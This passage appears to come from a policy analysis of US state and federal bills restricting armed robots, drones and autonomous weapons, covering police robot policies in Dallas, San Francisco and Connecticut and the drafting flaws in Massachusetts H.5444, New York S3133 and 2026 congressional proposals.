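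Subsection (d), which exempts the military and its contractors, does not define "defense industrial company". A small firm that builds a gun mount for a larger contractor usually has no contract of its own with the Department of Defense, so it might need a waiver from the attorney general. A company that arms uncrewed boats for the Coast Guard might need one too, because the Coast Guard belongs to the Department of Homeland Security.

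The attorney general could grant waivers for education, entertainment, and developing technology that stops people from arming robots illegally. Separate clauses allow the police some uses of armed robots and require them to report each use.

Subsection (g) would let individuals sue over a violation for damages or a court order to stop it, and a losing defendant would pay the plaintiff's legal costs. A woman whose neighbour flew an armed drone over her garden could ask a judge for an order without waiting for a prosecutor to act. The bill sets no minimum award, so if she had suffered no injury, she might win little beyond the order and her costs.

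The bill is weakest on what happens when it takes effect. It has no amnesty or procedure for surrendering an armed robot, and an owner could not sell it or give it to a friend because transferring one would be a crime. Massachusetts laws normally take effect 90 days after the governor signs them, which would give the owner time to take the robot apart. But people who need a waiver must wait for the attorney general to write the rules, and the bill sets no deadline for that. A university whose students still had a waiver application pending when the law took effect would have to dismantle their robot or risk prosecution. Adding a sentence that delays the ban until the waiver system is open would solve this problem.

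### Stalled in the Massachusetts Senate

Massachusetts legislators have filed similar bills in every session since 2017, according to Young's *Mass. House approves `weaponized' drone bill*. In July 2024 the state Senate approved a ban on making, selling or possessing armed robots as an amendment to an economic development bill, according to Senator Michael Moore's *Senate Approves $2.86 Billion to Boost Life Sciences* (2024). The final law left out the ban. Moore later proposed a "Responsible Robotics" amendment to a budget bill but withdrew it, according to the Massachusetts Legislature.

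The House first voted on a separate bill in 2026. In October 2025 its Judiciary Committee merged proposals by Representatives Michael Finn and Lindsay Sabadosa, and the Ways and Means Committee replaced the result with H.5444 the following May. The House passed it on May 20 by 155 votes to 1. Young reported that the dissenter, Republican John Gaskey, did not speak about the bill on the floor.

The bill reached the Senate the next day and went to its Ways and Means Committee. The law firm Mintz's analysis, *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics*, gave it a realistic chance of becoming law before formal sessions ended on July 31. The Senate could pass it alone or include it in another economic development bill. At the start of September, LegiScan's *Legislative Research* page for the bill still showed no action after May 21, and by early December nobody had reported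 a Senate vote.

New rules let legislators hold formal sessions after the July 31 deadline on bills in conference committees, where six members negotiate a compromise between the two chambers, as Healy explained in *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore* (2026). This exception does not apply to H.5444, because the Senate has not passed any version of it. The Senate could still pass the bill in an informal session, but a single member can block a bill there by objecting.

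Any bill that has not reached Governor Maura Healey by January 5, 2027 will expire, and its supporters will have to start again. The House majority leader said in November that he did not expect the legislature to finish even the 13 bills already in negotiation (Lisinski, 2026, *Lower your expectations*). H.5444 will therefore probably expire, despite its 155 votes in the House.

### New York's fines

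New York's Responsible Robotics Act would ban much the same machines, but with no prison term. Anyone who knowingly broke it would pay a civil penalty of $25,000 to $100,000, according to the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025). The minimum penalty would equal the largest fine under section 363. When the sponsors introduced an earlier version in 2024, they said it would create criminal offences, according to the New York State Assembly's *NYS Assemblyman Clyde Vanel and Senator Jeremy Cooney Introduce NYS Responsible Robotics*.

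Those fines would matter most to sellers. Since 2024 an Ohio company has offered a robot dog with a flamethrower for $9,420, so even the minimum penalty would exceed the price of two. Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots* reported that videos of flamethrowers on robots and drones helped prompt the New York bill, which lists flamethrowers. The Massachusetts list omits them, and the company advertises its robot for melting snow and clearing brush, so its lawyers could argue in Massachusetts that it was not designed to injure people.

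The New York bill, S3133, would ban making, arming, selling and using an armed robot, but not possessing one. Anyone harmed by a violation could sue for $500 to $2,000 in fixed damages, plus punitive damages and legal costs. Fixed damages help a plaintiff who was frightened but not hurt, because she doesn't have to prove a dollar value for her fear.

S3133 also lets officials write regulations before the ban takes effect, 90 days after the bill becomes law. The bill exempts defence companies and lets government officials use armed robots to dispose of explosives or, in an emergency, to destroy property, but its drafters seem to have forgotten the military. It does not mention the armed forces or the National Guard, even though the New York Air National Guard flies Reaper drones from Syracuse. Federal law would probably protect the crews, but the drafters could have removed any doubt by copying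 the exemption in the Massachusetts bill.

S3133 has not advanced as far as H.5444. It was referred again to the Senate's Consumer Protection Committee on January 7, 2026, and was still there in April, according to BillTrack50's *NY S03133*. It will lapse when the two-year session ends at the end of December.

Legislators in Arkansas and Illinois have proposed similar bans. The Arkansas General Assembly's *HB1504* (2025) describes robots and weapons in almost the same words as the Massachusetts and New York bills. The Illinois General Assembly's *Drone Safety and Interference Prevention Act* (2026), introduced in February, would forbid private drone operators to use lethal or non-lethal weapons.

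In 2024, a California bill got further than the Massachusetts bill, which Mintz calls the farthest advanced of its kind. Both chambers passed the California bill unanimously, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it because he thought it would restrict the police too much. A later California bill, SB 93, would have made operating an armed robot an infraction, the least serious kind of offence, according to CalMatters' *SB 93*. It also failed, as GovBuddy's *SB 93* records.

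### Whether existing crimes are enough

Killing someone with a robot is already murder, so a critic can fairly ask what a new crime would add. Michael Day, who presented H.5444 to the Massachusetts House, answered that the state does not "wait for tragedy to occur". He gave two examples, which Young reported. In November 2024 the authorities caught a Tennessee man preparing to attack an electricity substation with a bomb-carrying drone. In May 2026 an Arizona court sent a teenager to prison for planning to explode a drone at a Phoenix pride parade.

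Both examples support the critic's argument. Federal prosecutors charged the Tennessee man with attempting to use a weapon of mass destruction and attempting to destroy an energy facility. Arizona prosecutors charged the teenager with terrorism and conspiracy. In each case existing law let the authorities act before anyone was hurt, and the penalties were heavier than a first offender would face under H.5444.

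But these prosecutions depended on evidence of the suspects' intent. In Tennessee, undercover FBI employees had discussed the plan with the man and supplied fake explosives. A person who builds a similar weapon alone and in secret is harder to charge with an attempt. Bomb cases are also easier to prosecute than gun cases, because making an unregistered bomb is already a federal crime. In many places, a lawfully bought rifle remains legal when its owner bolts it to a robot dog.

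The Connecticut gun drone is therefore a better argument for the bill than either of Day's examples. Its maker had announced no plan to hurt anyone, and the local police knew about the drone but could find no law against it. Section 363 now covers cases like this for flying robots. H.5444 would mainly add a rule for ground robots, a ban on possessing armed robots of both types, and criminal liability for companies that sell them.

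### Eighteen months for a video

The Connecticut teenager's case also shows the problem with the mandatory sentence. If he had filmed his gun drone in Massachusetts under H.5444, a judge who convicted him would have had to imprison him for at least 18 months, although he had hurt nobody. The bill would also stop the court from continuing the case without a finding, which in Massachusetts usually lets a first offender avoid a conviction if he stays out of trouble. The court could not place the case on file either, which would leave it without a sentence.

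Supporters could reply that an armed drone is at least as dangerous as an illegal pistol, and that a fixed sentence gives a clear warning. The warning works only if people know about the law and expect the police to enforce it. Prosecutors who think 18 months is absurd for a student's experiment may charge him with something else or nothing at all. They would then enforce the law least reliably in the ordinary cases the legislature wrote it for.

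The proposals and laws differ enormously in how severely they would treat the same act:

| Law or bill | Banned acts | Penalty for a first offence | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 363 (federal) | Operating an armed drone | Civil penalty of up to $25,000 | In force since 2018 |
| Vermont | Arming a drone, or firing a projectile from one | Up to a year in prison, a fine of up to $1,000, or both | In force |
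| Nevada | Arming a drone | Felony, with a heavier penalty for firing the weapon | In force |
| Massachusetts H.5444 | Making, modifying, selling, transferring, possessing or operating an armed robot | 18 months to five years in prison | Passed the House |
| New York S3133 | Making, modifying, selling, transferring, arming or using an armed robot | Civil penalty of $25,000 to $100,000 | In committee at last report |
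| California SB 93 | Operating an armed robot | A fine | Failed |

Nevada's approach is the most sensible for a bill that bans possession. A legislature could set a modest penalty with no minimum for keeping or arming a robot, and reserve long sentences for people who fire it near others or sell it to someone they know is dangerous. The police could still take the weapon away before anyone was hurt.

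### Gun rights

Someone convicted under H.5444 would probably invoke the Second Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects the right to "keep and bear arms". In 2008 the Supreme Court held that the amendment protects weapons in common use for lawful purposes, but not "dangerous and unusual" ones. Since 2022 a government defending a gun law has also had to show that the law fits the country's historical tradition of regulating firearms.

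In 1771 New Jersey imposed a fine of six pounds for setting a trap gun, which fired when somebody touched a string, and called the practice "a most dangerous method." The law is a close precedent for banning autonomous sentry guns, which also fire with nobody present to judge whether they should. It is a weaker precedent for banning teleoperated weapons, because the owner decides on every shot.

The state has a better argument for banning teleoperated weapons. The Supreme Court explained in 2008 that to "bear" arms means to carry them, and nobody carries a rifle mounted on a robot dog. The right to "keep" arms is harder for the state to overcome, because H.5444 applies inside the home. However, the bill would let a licensed owner keep both the rifle and the robot as long as he did not join them, so it would do little to limit his ability to defend himself.

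Massachusetts lawmakers have some reason to be cautious about banning even less-lethal weapons. The state once banned civilians from owning stun guns, and its highest court upheld the ban. The U.S. Supreme Court threw out that ruling in 2016, and the state court struck down the ban two years later. H.5444 also covers robots armed with stun guns. Armed robots are not in common use, but courts have yet to decide whether a protected weapon becomes "unusual" when it is mounted on a robot.

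### Robot fights, films and disabled hunters

In combat robotics, competitors build machines that fight in an arena with hammers, spinning blades and sometimes flamethrowers. A competitor and instructor asked for an exemption in a comment on the New York State Senate's page for S3133. The commenter noted that the largest league in the Northeast is based in Connecticut, that more than 1,500 different robots have competed there since 2018, and that many travelled through New York to get there. The University at Buffalo and the Rochester Institute of Technology have also held competitions.

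S3133 probably doesn't cover most of these machines because, like H.5444, it defines a weapon by its danger to people. But it also lists flamethrowers and kinetic projectiles as examples, so a judge might conclude that anything on the list counts, whatever its builder meant it to hit. Few students would want to take that risk when the fine is at least $25,000.

New York's S3133 has no waivers for entertainment or education, so film-makers who put a prop rifle on a robot would be worse off there than in Massachusetts. Even with waivers, a school robotics club in Massachusetts might need the attorney general's permission for a harmless event. If the law itself exempted robots that fight only inside an enclosed arena and props that cannot fire, their users would not need to apply for waivers.

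The hardest case is paralysed hunters, the group Lockwood said he wanted to serve. Some use a joystick to aim a rifle on a motorised mount and fire it by sipping or puffing on a tube. H.5444 might cover such a mount because its wording on movement and distance is unclear. The attorney general might accept hunting as "entertainment", but nobody should have to rely on that to avoid prison. Most gun owners could comply with the ban by keeping their guns off robots, but these hunters may have no other way to shoot. The bill needs an exception for a person with a disability who is next to the weapon and controls each shot. That exception would not cover Lockwood's website, because its customers were nowhere near the rifle.

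## Restricting armed police robots

American police steer nearly all their robots by remote control, so a law against autonomous weapons would not stop them from arming those robots. The San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy* lists 17 ground robots, five of them broken, all of which need an operator. New York's police have reportedly operated Spot, Boston Dynamics' robot dog, only by remote control, although it can operate by itself.

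Some legislators have tried to forbid police to arm robots at all, while others would make exceptions for jobs such as bomb disposal. The most permissive rules would let police use armed robots if they follow a written policy and report what they do.

### Dallas and Dixmont

On July 7, 2016, a gunman in Dallas killed five police officers and wounded several others. Police cornered him in a building and negotiated for hours. They then drove a bomb-disposal robot carrying explosives close to him and detonated them. As far as anyone knows, he was the first person American police killed with a robot. The police chief, David Brown, said the alternatives would have put officers in grave danger. In 2018, a grand jury declined to charge those involved.

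Police in Dixmont, Maine, used the same type of robot and explosive at the home of a man in a mental health crisis. Wood reports that the man had refused to come out and had fired from his window at an armoured police vehicle. The house collapsed in the blast, but the man survived.

### When an armed robot would help

Police chiefs argue that a robot can face a gunman in place of an officer. In 2016 Paul Melanson, a Connecticut chief, told legislators that police might need a robot when a suspect had barricaded himself in (The Washington Times, 2016). He also worried about someone flying a drone into an aircraft engine. In a San Francisco Police Department statement, the city's chief, William Scott, called lethal robots "a last resort option" against mass violence.

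Their argument is strongest when a gunman is still killing people and officers can't reach him safely. But a robot carrying a bomb would help in few of those cases, because bomb-disposal robots are slow, somebody has to attach the explosive first, and the blast may kill any hostages. A robot bomb works best against someone who is alone and cornered, which is also when police are most able to wait. Waiting was still risky in Dallas, because the gunman said he had planted bombs around the city and police did not yet know this was false.

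Robots also weaken the usual legal reason for killing a suspect. American police may use deadly force against someone who seriously threatens them or others. If only a robot is within the suspect's range, police can justify deadly force only by the threat to others. They can also use the robot to bring him a phone or watch him. A careful department might therefore kill fewer people once it had robots.

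EFF, a digital rights group, wants a complete ban on armed police robots, whether they are remote-controlled or autonomous and whether their weapons are lethal or less-lethal. It argues that an officer looking at a laptop miles away knows less about what is happening, has fewer chances to calm things down and may feel less empathy. The Rutherford Institute (2022), a civil liberties group, also warned San Francisco's supervisors that watching remotely limits an officer's understanding.

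EFF adds that police tend to use emergency equipment in ordinary cases. Its example is the cell-site simulator, a phone-tracking device that came from foreign battlefields. Police adopted it to fight terrorism and later used it to catch a man who had stolen $57 worth of food. Robot bombs had not spread like this by 2022, when there was no known second killing like the one in Dallas. But they are awkward to use, and a drone with tear gas would be much easier to send to a protest, so EFF's warning is more convincing for less-lethal weapons.

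Hackers could also take control of armed police robots. In 2016 the researcher Nils Rodday found a way to hijack a $35,000 surveillance drone that police forces around the world used. If police armed such a drone, a hijacker would control a weapon as well as a camera. Controlling ground robots through a cable, as many bomb-disposal models allow, would reduce this risk.

### New York's fifteen-line ban

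In February 2021 New York police took an unarmed Spot robot to a crime scene in the Bronx. City council member Ben Kallos reportedly watched the footage "in horror", and on March 18 he and Vanessa Gibson introduced Int. 2240. The amended version, Int. 2240-A, was fifteen lines long. It prohibited using armed robots or using any robot in a potentially deadly way, as well as attempting or threatening to do either.

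The bill had no exception for emergencies, so it would have outlawed a bomb like the one in Dallas. Its ban on threats would also have stopped police from sending in an armed robot just to frighten somebody into surrendering. Bomb squads could have carried on as before, since their tools are not designed to hurt people.

Human Rights Watch's *Don't Arm Robots in Policing* called the bill a model for other governments. Most of its argument concerned machines that attack people without meaningful human control, but the bill would mainly have affected robots that officers steer. Its more relevant argument was that manufacturers' contracts, such as those in which Boston Dynamics forbids customers to arm its robots, are no substitute for a law. Wood noted that a company can change its terms from one contract to the next. Mintz reports that Boston Dynamics and five other companies also promised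 in 2022 not to arm their robots, but does not name the maker of the Dallas robot among them.

The council never passed the bill, which lapsed at the end of 2021, when Kallos left office. Police had already returned the robot dog that spring after public criticism, so the bill had lost some of its urgency. In 2023 the city announced it was buying two more robot dogs.

### San Francisco changes its mind

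A California law, AB 481, requires police to get approval from their local legislature for military equipment, including remote-controlled robots. The legislature may approve equipment only if no reasonable alternative would keep officers and civilians as safe. The San Francisco Police Department (2023) says it submitted its policy in May 2022 and the city held 11 public hearings on it. The draft allowed robots to kill when someone's life was in imminent danger and the risk "outweighs any other force option". Symon (2022) reported in *San Francisco Board of Supervisors Approve Police Robots For Deadly Force Situations* that police had in mind robots carrying explosives.

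The city's supervisors approved the policy by 8 votes to 3 on November 29, according to the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Meeting Minutes* (2022). Before the vote, they added two limits. Officers would first have to try other kinds of force or de-escalation, or conclude that these would fail. Only the chief or one of two senior deputies could authorise a robot to kill.

The following Monday more than 100 people protested at City Hall. A press release from Supervisor Dean Preston, *Following Local and International Outcry, San Francisco Reverses Course*, also mentioned doubts about whether the first vote had met the state's transparency requirements.

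When the San Francisco Board of Supervisors met again on December 6, it nearly loosened the policy by mistake. The first motion, which passed 6–5, deleted the limits the board had added a week earlier. Read literally, it would have restored the police's original wording, which allowed robots to kill. The supervisors unanimously cancelled that vote, then passed a motion 8–3 that also added the sentence "robots will not be used as a deadly force option."

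Five San Francisco supervisors who had voted to allow lethal police robots voted a week later to ban them. One of them, Gordon Mar, said he had grown "increasingly uncomfortable" with the precedent the policy set for other cities, according to POLICE Magazine's *San Francisco Officials Change Mind, Prohibit Use of Deadly Force* (2022). Symon's *SF Board of Supervisors Reverses Ruling On Police Using Robots* (2022) reported that supporters of the original policy accused the board of not caring about officers' lives.

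The supervisors also sent a copy of the robot policy back to a committee and could have allowed lethal robots later (Fortune, 2022). But the policy on the department's website in 2026 still contains the ban.

The ban limits how police use robots but doesn't restrict the equipment they attach to them. The department owns two water-firing disrupters that fit on robots. Its policy lists them with its door-breaching equipment, which officers may use against barricaded suspects and in hostage rescues. Officers could therefore take a robot with a disrupter to a standoff, as long as nobody used it to kill.

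### Drones with stun guns and tear gas

In June 2022, nine days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, the company Axon announced plans for a drone armed with a Taser stun gun. A remote operator would fly the drone toward a school shooter and fire the Taser. A few weeks earlier, Axon's ethics board had voted 8–4 against even a limited trial with police. Nine board members resigned, arguing that the drone had no realistic chance of stopping mass shootings, and Axon paused the project.

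Another company, Campus Guardian Angel, has since offered schools drones that can carry pepper spray and are flown at an attacker by remote pilots. In 2025 Florida set aside money for a trial. A rule that binds only the police, like New York's, would not cover a private company's drones. The Massachusetts robot bill, H.5444, would cover them, and its waiver for "educational" purposes probably would not apply, because defending a school is not education.

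North Dakota's 2015 law bans lethal weapons on police drones but leaves less-lethal ones legal by not prohibiting them. The sponsor had wanted to ban all weapons, but a police association persuaded legislators to ban only lethal ones. The state is nonetheless known as the first to arm police drones. The partial ban explains why *Connecticut Bill Would Allow Weaponized Drones for Police* (Nyczepir, 2017) both describes North Dakota as the first state to weaponise drones and lists it among those that forbid police to use armed ones.

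### How Connecticut's ban came to be seen as arming police

Connecticut legislators tried to restrict armed drones three years in a row. In a 2014 study, a legislative committee recommended that police not use drones to operate weapons. Its 2015 bill included that ban and passed the state Senate 36–0 on June 2, according to LegiScan's *CT SB00974* (2015). The session ended the next day without a vote in the House.

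By the next session, a local teenager's videos of drones with a handgun and a flamethrower had made the subject urgent. House Bill 5274 at first banned armed drones for the public but not for the police. In *Written Testimony Supporting House Bill 5274*, McGuire (2016) explained that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) supported the bill but objected to this omission. Police chiefs asked to be allowed to use armed drones in emergencies. Another committee unanimously approved a separate bill, SB 148, that restricted both civilians and police. Connecticut House Democrats' *PRI Committee Endorses Drones Bill* (2016) explained that an error with an airborne weapon puts more of the community at risk.

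The House sided with the ACLU, voting 131–14 on April 29, 2016 for a version of HB 5274 that made it a crime for anyone to fly an armed drone, punishable by up to ten years in prison. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning the Use of Drones* (2016) contains only one exception for police, for authorised officers detecting, detonating or disposing of explosives. The House also removed the bill's reference to "other technology" that lets a person control a weapon remotely, so the ban no longer covered ground robots.

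This bill did not become law, although NACDL's *DDIC*, a guide from an association of criminal defence lawyers, lists it among Connecticut's enacted laws. The legislative history in LegiScan's *CT HB05274* (2016) ends on April 30, when the bill went on the Senate's calendar, and the Senate never voted on it. A year later, the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 7260* (2017) described the ban on armed drones in the next bill as a new crime.

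The next bill, HB 7260, also began with a ban for police. Its first version, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning the Use and Regulation of Drones* (2017), would have barred them from flying armed drones except to deal with explosives. It would not have stopped them from using an armed ground robot, as police did in Dallas.

The police chiefs' association called the limits "premature" because nobody yet understood how criminals might use drones. David McGuire of the ACLU replied that it is easier to amend a law later than to take away a technology police already use, according to The Day's *Connecticut again weighs regulating police drones* (2017).

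On March 29, the Judiciary Committee approved a rewritten bill 34–7. It kept the ban for civilians but let police arm drones with lethal or less-lethal weapons. The state's police training council would write a model policy, and departments would publish yearly reports on their drone flights. They would not have to report whether a drone had been armed or had hurt anyone, so that information would appear only if a department's own categories covered it.

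Senator Edwin Gomes voted for the bill but told the *Connecticut Post* that police who had such a weapon would use it to kill. Senator John Kissel, another supporter, imagined that police would use only less-lethal weapons, as in North Dakota, but the bill left that choice to them. The state president of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, opposed the bill because he feared police would misuse armed drones. The ACLU had supported the original version but came to oppose the bill.

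McNabb (2017), in *Connecticut Decides Against "Weaponized" Drones for Law Enforcement*, wrote that the public and the media came to see the bill entirely as one that would let police use armed drones. But no Connecticut law banned armed police drones at the time, so the exemption mostly preserved a freedom police already had. The lack of a ban had drawn little attention, but writing an exemption into the bill looked like approval of armed police drones.

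The House sent the bill to the Public Safety and Security Committee, which stopped it on May 1, 2017. The ACLU of Connecticut (2017) described this as a vote to reject the bill, while LegiScan's *CT HB07260* (2017) lists the official action as "No Action". The ACLU called the defeat a victory, but police remained as free to arm drones as before. The civilian ban and the requirement for police to get warrants for many drone flights also failed to become law.

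Connecticut passed a partial ban in 2020, in a list of military equipment that police may no longer acquire. The list includes armed drones, but only military-designed ones that the Defense Department classifies under its programme for passing equipment to police (Connecticut General Assembly, 2020). A department that attached a stun gun to an ordinary commercial drone would probably not break this law.

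### What Massachusetts would let police do

The police clause in H.5444 is narrower than news reports made it sound. During an imminent threat of death or serious injury, the text from the Massachusetts House of Representatives allows police to use armed robots only for "the destruction of property." Police could use an armed robot to blow open a door and reach a hostage, but not to attack the hostage-taker. Young and Winchester News (2026) both reported that police could use armed robots for bomb disposal and for imminent threats, which could be read as allowing police to kill a gunman as they did in Dallas.

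The clause depends on the purpose of the explosion rather than its effect, so police in Dixmont could have argued that they were destroying a house, although a man was inside it. Banning explosions near people would rule out that argument, but it would also stop police from blasting open a door with a gunman behind it. A better rule would forbid using the robot to injure someone and require police to show that they had tried to avoid injuring anyone.

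The clause also lets police "possess or operate" an armed robot, but not make or modify one, or buy one from a company that would be breaking the law by selling it. An officer who fixed a breaching charge to a robot might be illegally modifying it, if the charge counted as a weapon. An earlier version of the bill let police only "operate" armed robots, so the drafters fixed only part of this problem.

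The bill's ban on using robots to restrain people also applies to police, so they could use a robot to blow open a door but not to hold down an armed person inside.

Under H.5444, police would need a warrant to send a robot onto private property only if it had a weapon or disrupter. Winchester News reported that the requirement would cover any drone or robot, which was broadly true of the earlier version. The constitutional limits on searches would still apply to a camera drone, but the bill would add nothing to them.

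Limits on the police could also cost the bill the governor's signature, as they did in California in 2024.

The table shows what police could do with robots under each rule, leaving aside the ordinary limits on police use of force. The North Dakota law and the 2016 Connecticut bill cover only drones.

| Rule | Kill a cornered gunman | Blast open a door to reach hostages | Use tear gas on a person | Dispose of a bomb |
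|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City Int. 2240-A | No | Yes, unless likely to kill or badly injure | Yes | Yes |
| San Francisco policy | No | Yes | Only if supervisors approve the equipment | Yes |
| North Dakota | No | Unclear: the charge may be a lethal weapon | Yes | Yes |
| Connecticut, 2016 House version | No | No | No | Yes |
| Connecticut, 2017 committee version | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
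| Massachusetts H.5444 | No | Yes | No | Yes |

### What counts as a use

Reporting rules are useful only if the police follow them. San Francisco must publish a report on its police equipment every year, but in 2024 Supervisor Dean Preston sent the police a letter of inquiry about it, according to 48 Hills (2024). The department has since reported more promptly, posting its 2025 annual report on January 22, 2026, three years after the policy took effect.

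Police can also publish a report on time but leave out important information. AFSC (2025), a Quaker organisation, found that some California agencies count a rifle as "used" only when an officer fires it, not when an officer points it at someone, although the state's police training commission says officers should report each time they point one at a person. Los Angeles police exclude "deployment", which they define as publicly displaying the equipment.

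H.5444 has the same weakness. It would require police to report every three months on each "use" of an armed robot, including its target and purpose, but does not define "use". A department might point a robot's tear gas launcher at the crowd at a protest and report nothing because nobody fired. New York's earlier bill avoided this by covering "use, attempted use or threatened use", and Massachusetts could copy those words into its reporting rule.

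## Binding a country's own armed forces

A legislature can forbid its own army to use a weapon without any other country's agreement. The US Constitution lets Congress make rules for the armed forces and decide what they may buy, although the president commands them. In 2026 members of Congress introduced at least six bills on autonomous weapons and military AI, and a Senate committee added rules on both to the yearly defence policy bill. The main proposals would all leave remote-controlled weapons legal.

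### A rule the Pentagon wrote for itself

For now, the main American rule is Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's 2023 policy on autonomy in weapons. Its standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that has lacked a clear definition, as Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out. The directive requires realistic testing, a legal review and, for many autonomous weapons, the approval of three senior officials. It does not ban any autonomous weapons, so American forces could use a drone that hunts for "military trucks" by itself if the officials approved.

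The deputy secretary of defense can sign a new version of the directive without a vote in Congress or public consultation. A law passed in December 2023 requires the department to notify Congress within 30 days of a change, but the new version may already be in force by then. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior officials' review of a weapon when there is an urgent military need.

A dispute with a supplier drew attention to how little the law requires. Early in 2026, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons*, the Pentagon's use of AI in the raid caused tension with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, over the company's limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use the AI it bought for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic wanted to keep both limits.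 A statute would bind the department itself, whereas a contract binds only one supplier and the department can buy software from another.

### What the Senate committee proposed

On June 10, 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for 2027. Its rules on autonomous weapons largely follow a bill that two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, had introduced two days earlier, and include large parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The committee's Republican majority accepted the rules, the Arms Control Association reported.

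Section 1647 of the bill, which appears in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), would turn much of the directive into law:

- People must exercise appropriate levels of human judgment and consistently monitor autonomous weapons that use AI.
- Operators must have a means of stopping a weapon that behaves in an unintended or illegal way.
- Weapons must keep records of target data, the software's reasoning and the operator's actions, so that investigators can review an attack.
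- The Pentagon's testing office must check that weapons work in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts.
- A central repository must collect reports of failures and near misses, including cases in which a weapon picked the wrong target but did not fire.
- AI may not make the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The same section would make it official policy to "maximize uses of autonomy" as far as practicable, and it qualifies several of its requirements. Weapons must allow supervision and intervention only "to the maximum extent practicable" and "when appropriate given system design". A company that built a drone without a radio link could argue that the design made supervision inappropriate. But the section also requires, without qualification, a way to deactivate weapons that misbehave, and nobody could deactivate that drone in flight. The drafters would need to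 decide which rule takes precedence.

Section 1647 would also weaken the review it turns into law. A single under secretary, rather than three officials, could approve a weapon after consulting the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the defense secretary could delegate the approval to someone else. Each approval would last three years and cover any "substantially similar variant", although a small change in software can greatly change what a weapon attacks. The Arms Control Association adds that the administration has proposed cutting the testing office's budget by two-thirds. With so little money, the office might struggle to test every weapon properly.

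The most important words may be in the definition of an autonomous weapon, which does not count a weapon as autonomous solely because it uses terminal guidance "to acquire and track a target class" that a person designated at or before launch. A crew could load "military trucks" into a drone as the target class, launch it with no link, and claim that it was not an autonomous weapon. The directive doesn't allow this, because it requires an operator to select a particular target or group.

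A separate exception in section 1647 is much narrower, covering terminal guidance only when a person has "individually designated" the target and the software does not have to choose among several. The drafters may have meant the definition to match this exception. Replacing "target class" with "individual target or specific target group" would remove the conflict. The rule on human judgment also contains a wrong cross-reference, as the Massachusetts robot bill does. The rule excludes weapons "exempted by subsection (c)", but the exemptions are in subsection (d).

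Section 1647 has no waiver clause, but its closing provisions could serve as one. Under them, nothing in the section prevents the lawful use of military capabilities, or the rapid deployment of AI "in a national security crisis", a military conflict or a war. The rules would matter most at those times. The section is also meant to be temporary, lasting until the technology needs less oversight.

Section 1647 does not require a person to approve each strike. Section 1653 of the bill covers human oversight of the use of force, but the Arms Control Association concluded that the committee had largely endorsed the Pentagon's embrace of lethal autonomous weapons.

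### Asking Congress for each weapon

The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced on June 2, 2026, is the closest thing to a ban. It would bar the military from developing, buying or using autonomous weapons except for a few purposes, mainly defensive ones. For example, a supervised gun could protect a base or a crewed ship from incoming missiles.

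For any other autonomous weapon, the Pentagon would have to ask Congress for approval and explain why a semi-autonomous weapon, or an existing one with a human in the loop, could not do the job. Both chambers would then have to pass a joint resolution naming the weapon and its mission, and the president would have to sign it. The approval would expire after three years.

The bill limits Senate debate on such a resolution to ten hours and forbids amendments, but it sets no deadline for a vote in the House, so House leaders could block a weapon by not holding one. Supporters of a ban may want that, but the procedure is badly suited to drones whose software changes every few weeks. Congress would do better to approve a type of weapon with limits on where, when and against what the military may use it. The bill does let the Pentagon request approval for a whole category of systems at once.

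Gillibrand's bill has a more serious drafting problem. It lets the military use semi-autonomous weapons only if the defense secretary certifies that each has passed a legal review, testing and other checks. Its definition of these weapons includes "fire and forget" missiles, which American forces have used for decades. The bill has no transition period, so, read literally, it would stop them from firing these missiles on the day it became law. A year's delay for weapons already in service would solve this.

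### Naming a commander

Senator Adam Schiff's U.S. Senate bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), would allow autonomous weapons but require a "designated commander" to be accountable for "each engagement or class of engagements". The commander would need ultimate control over the use of force but would not have to approve every strike.

The bill defines this commander as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon. That could be a general on another continent, who would know far less about an attack than the captain who launched the drone. Naming a general might make the armed forces more careful about buying such weapons. For individual attacks, it would be better to name the most junior officer with both the authority and the information to stop the attack.

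Schiff's bill also bars an uncrewed weapon that loses contact, for example through jamming, from attacking targets that no operator has selected. A drone could still use terminal guidance to hit a truck that a soldier had marked. But the rule mentions "general classes or specific types of targets" among the things an operator may have selected beforehand, so a crew could argue that it had selected military trucks as a class before launch. The drafters probably added these words to make the rule stricter, but the wording may have weakened it.

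The three Senate texts also differ on software that recommends targets to people, a category that the Geneva definition of autonomous weapons leaves out. Section 1647 covers AI that helps confirm a target or decide whether to attack it. Gillibrand's bill would require a senior official to approve such software in writing, and Congress would normally get 15 days' notice before its first use. Schiff's bill covers software that recommends targets but exempts systems whose only purpose is to identify them. The maker of a program that lists suspected militants might claim that it only identifies people and that officers make the recommendations.

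### Checking targets without AI

On July 17, Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Tom Barrett introduced the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act in the House. In *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Beyer said the bill would ensure that a human decision-maker "always remains in the loop". The text Axios quoted is looser, requiring "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any intentionally lethal use of an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon. Because of the word "or", it would probably be enough for a person to watch the weapon and be able to stop it. Missile defences would be exempt.

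The bill's best idea is that, for the first five years, commanders would have to verify AI-generated targets using a source that does not rely on AI. This addresses the excessive trust in software that Kahn and colleagues found even among West Point cadets, because it gives officers something to compare with the software's answer.

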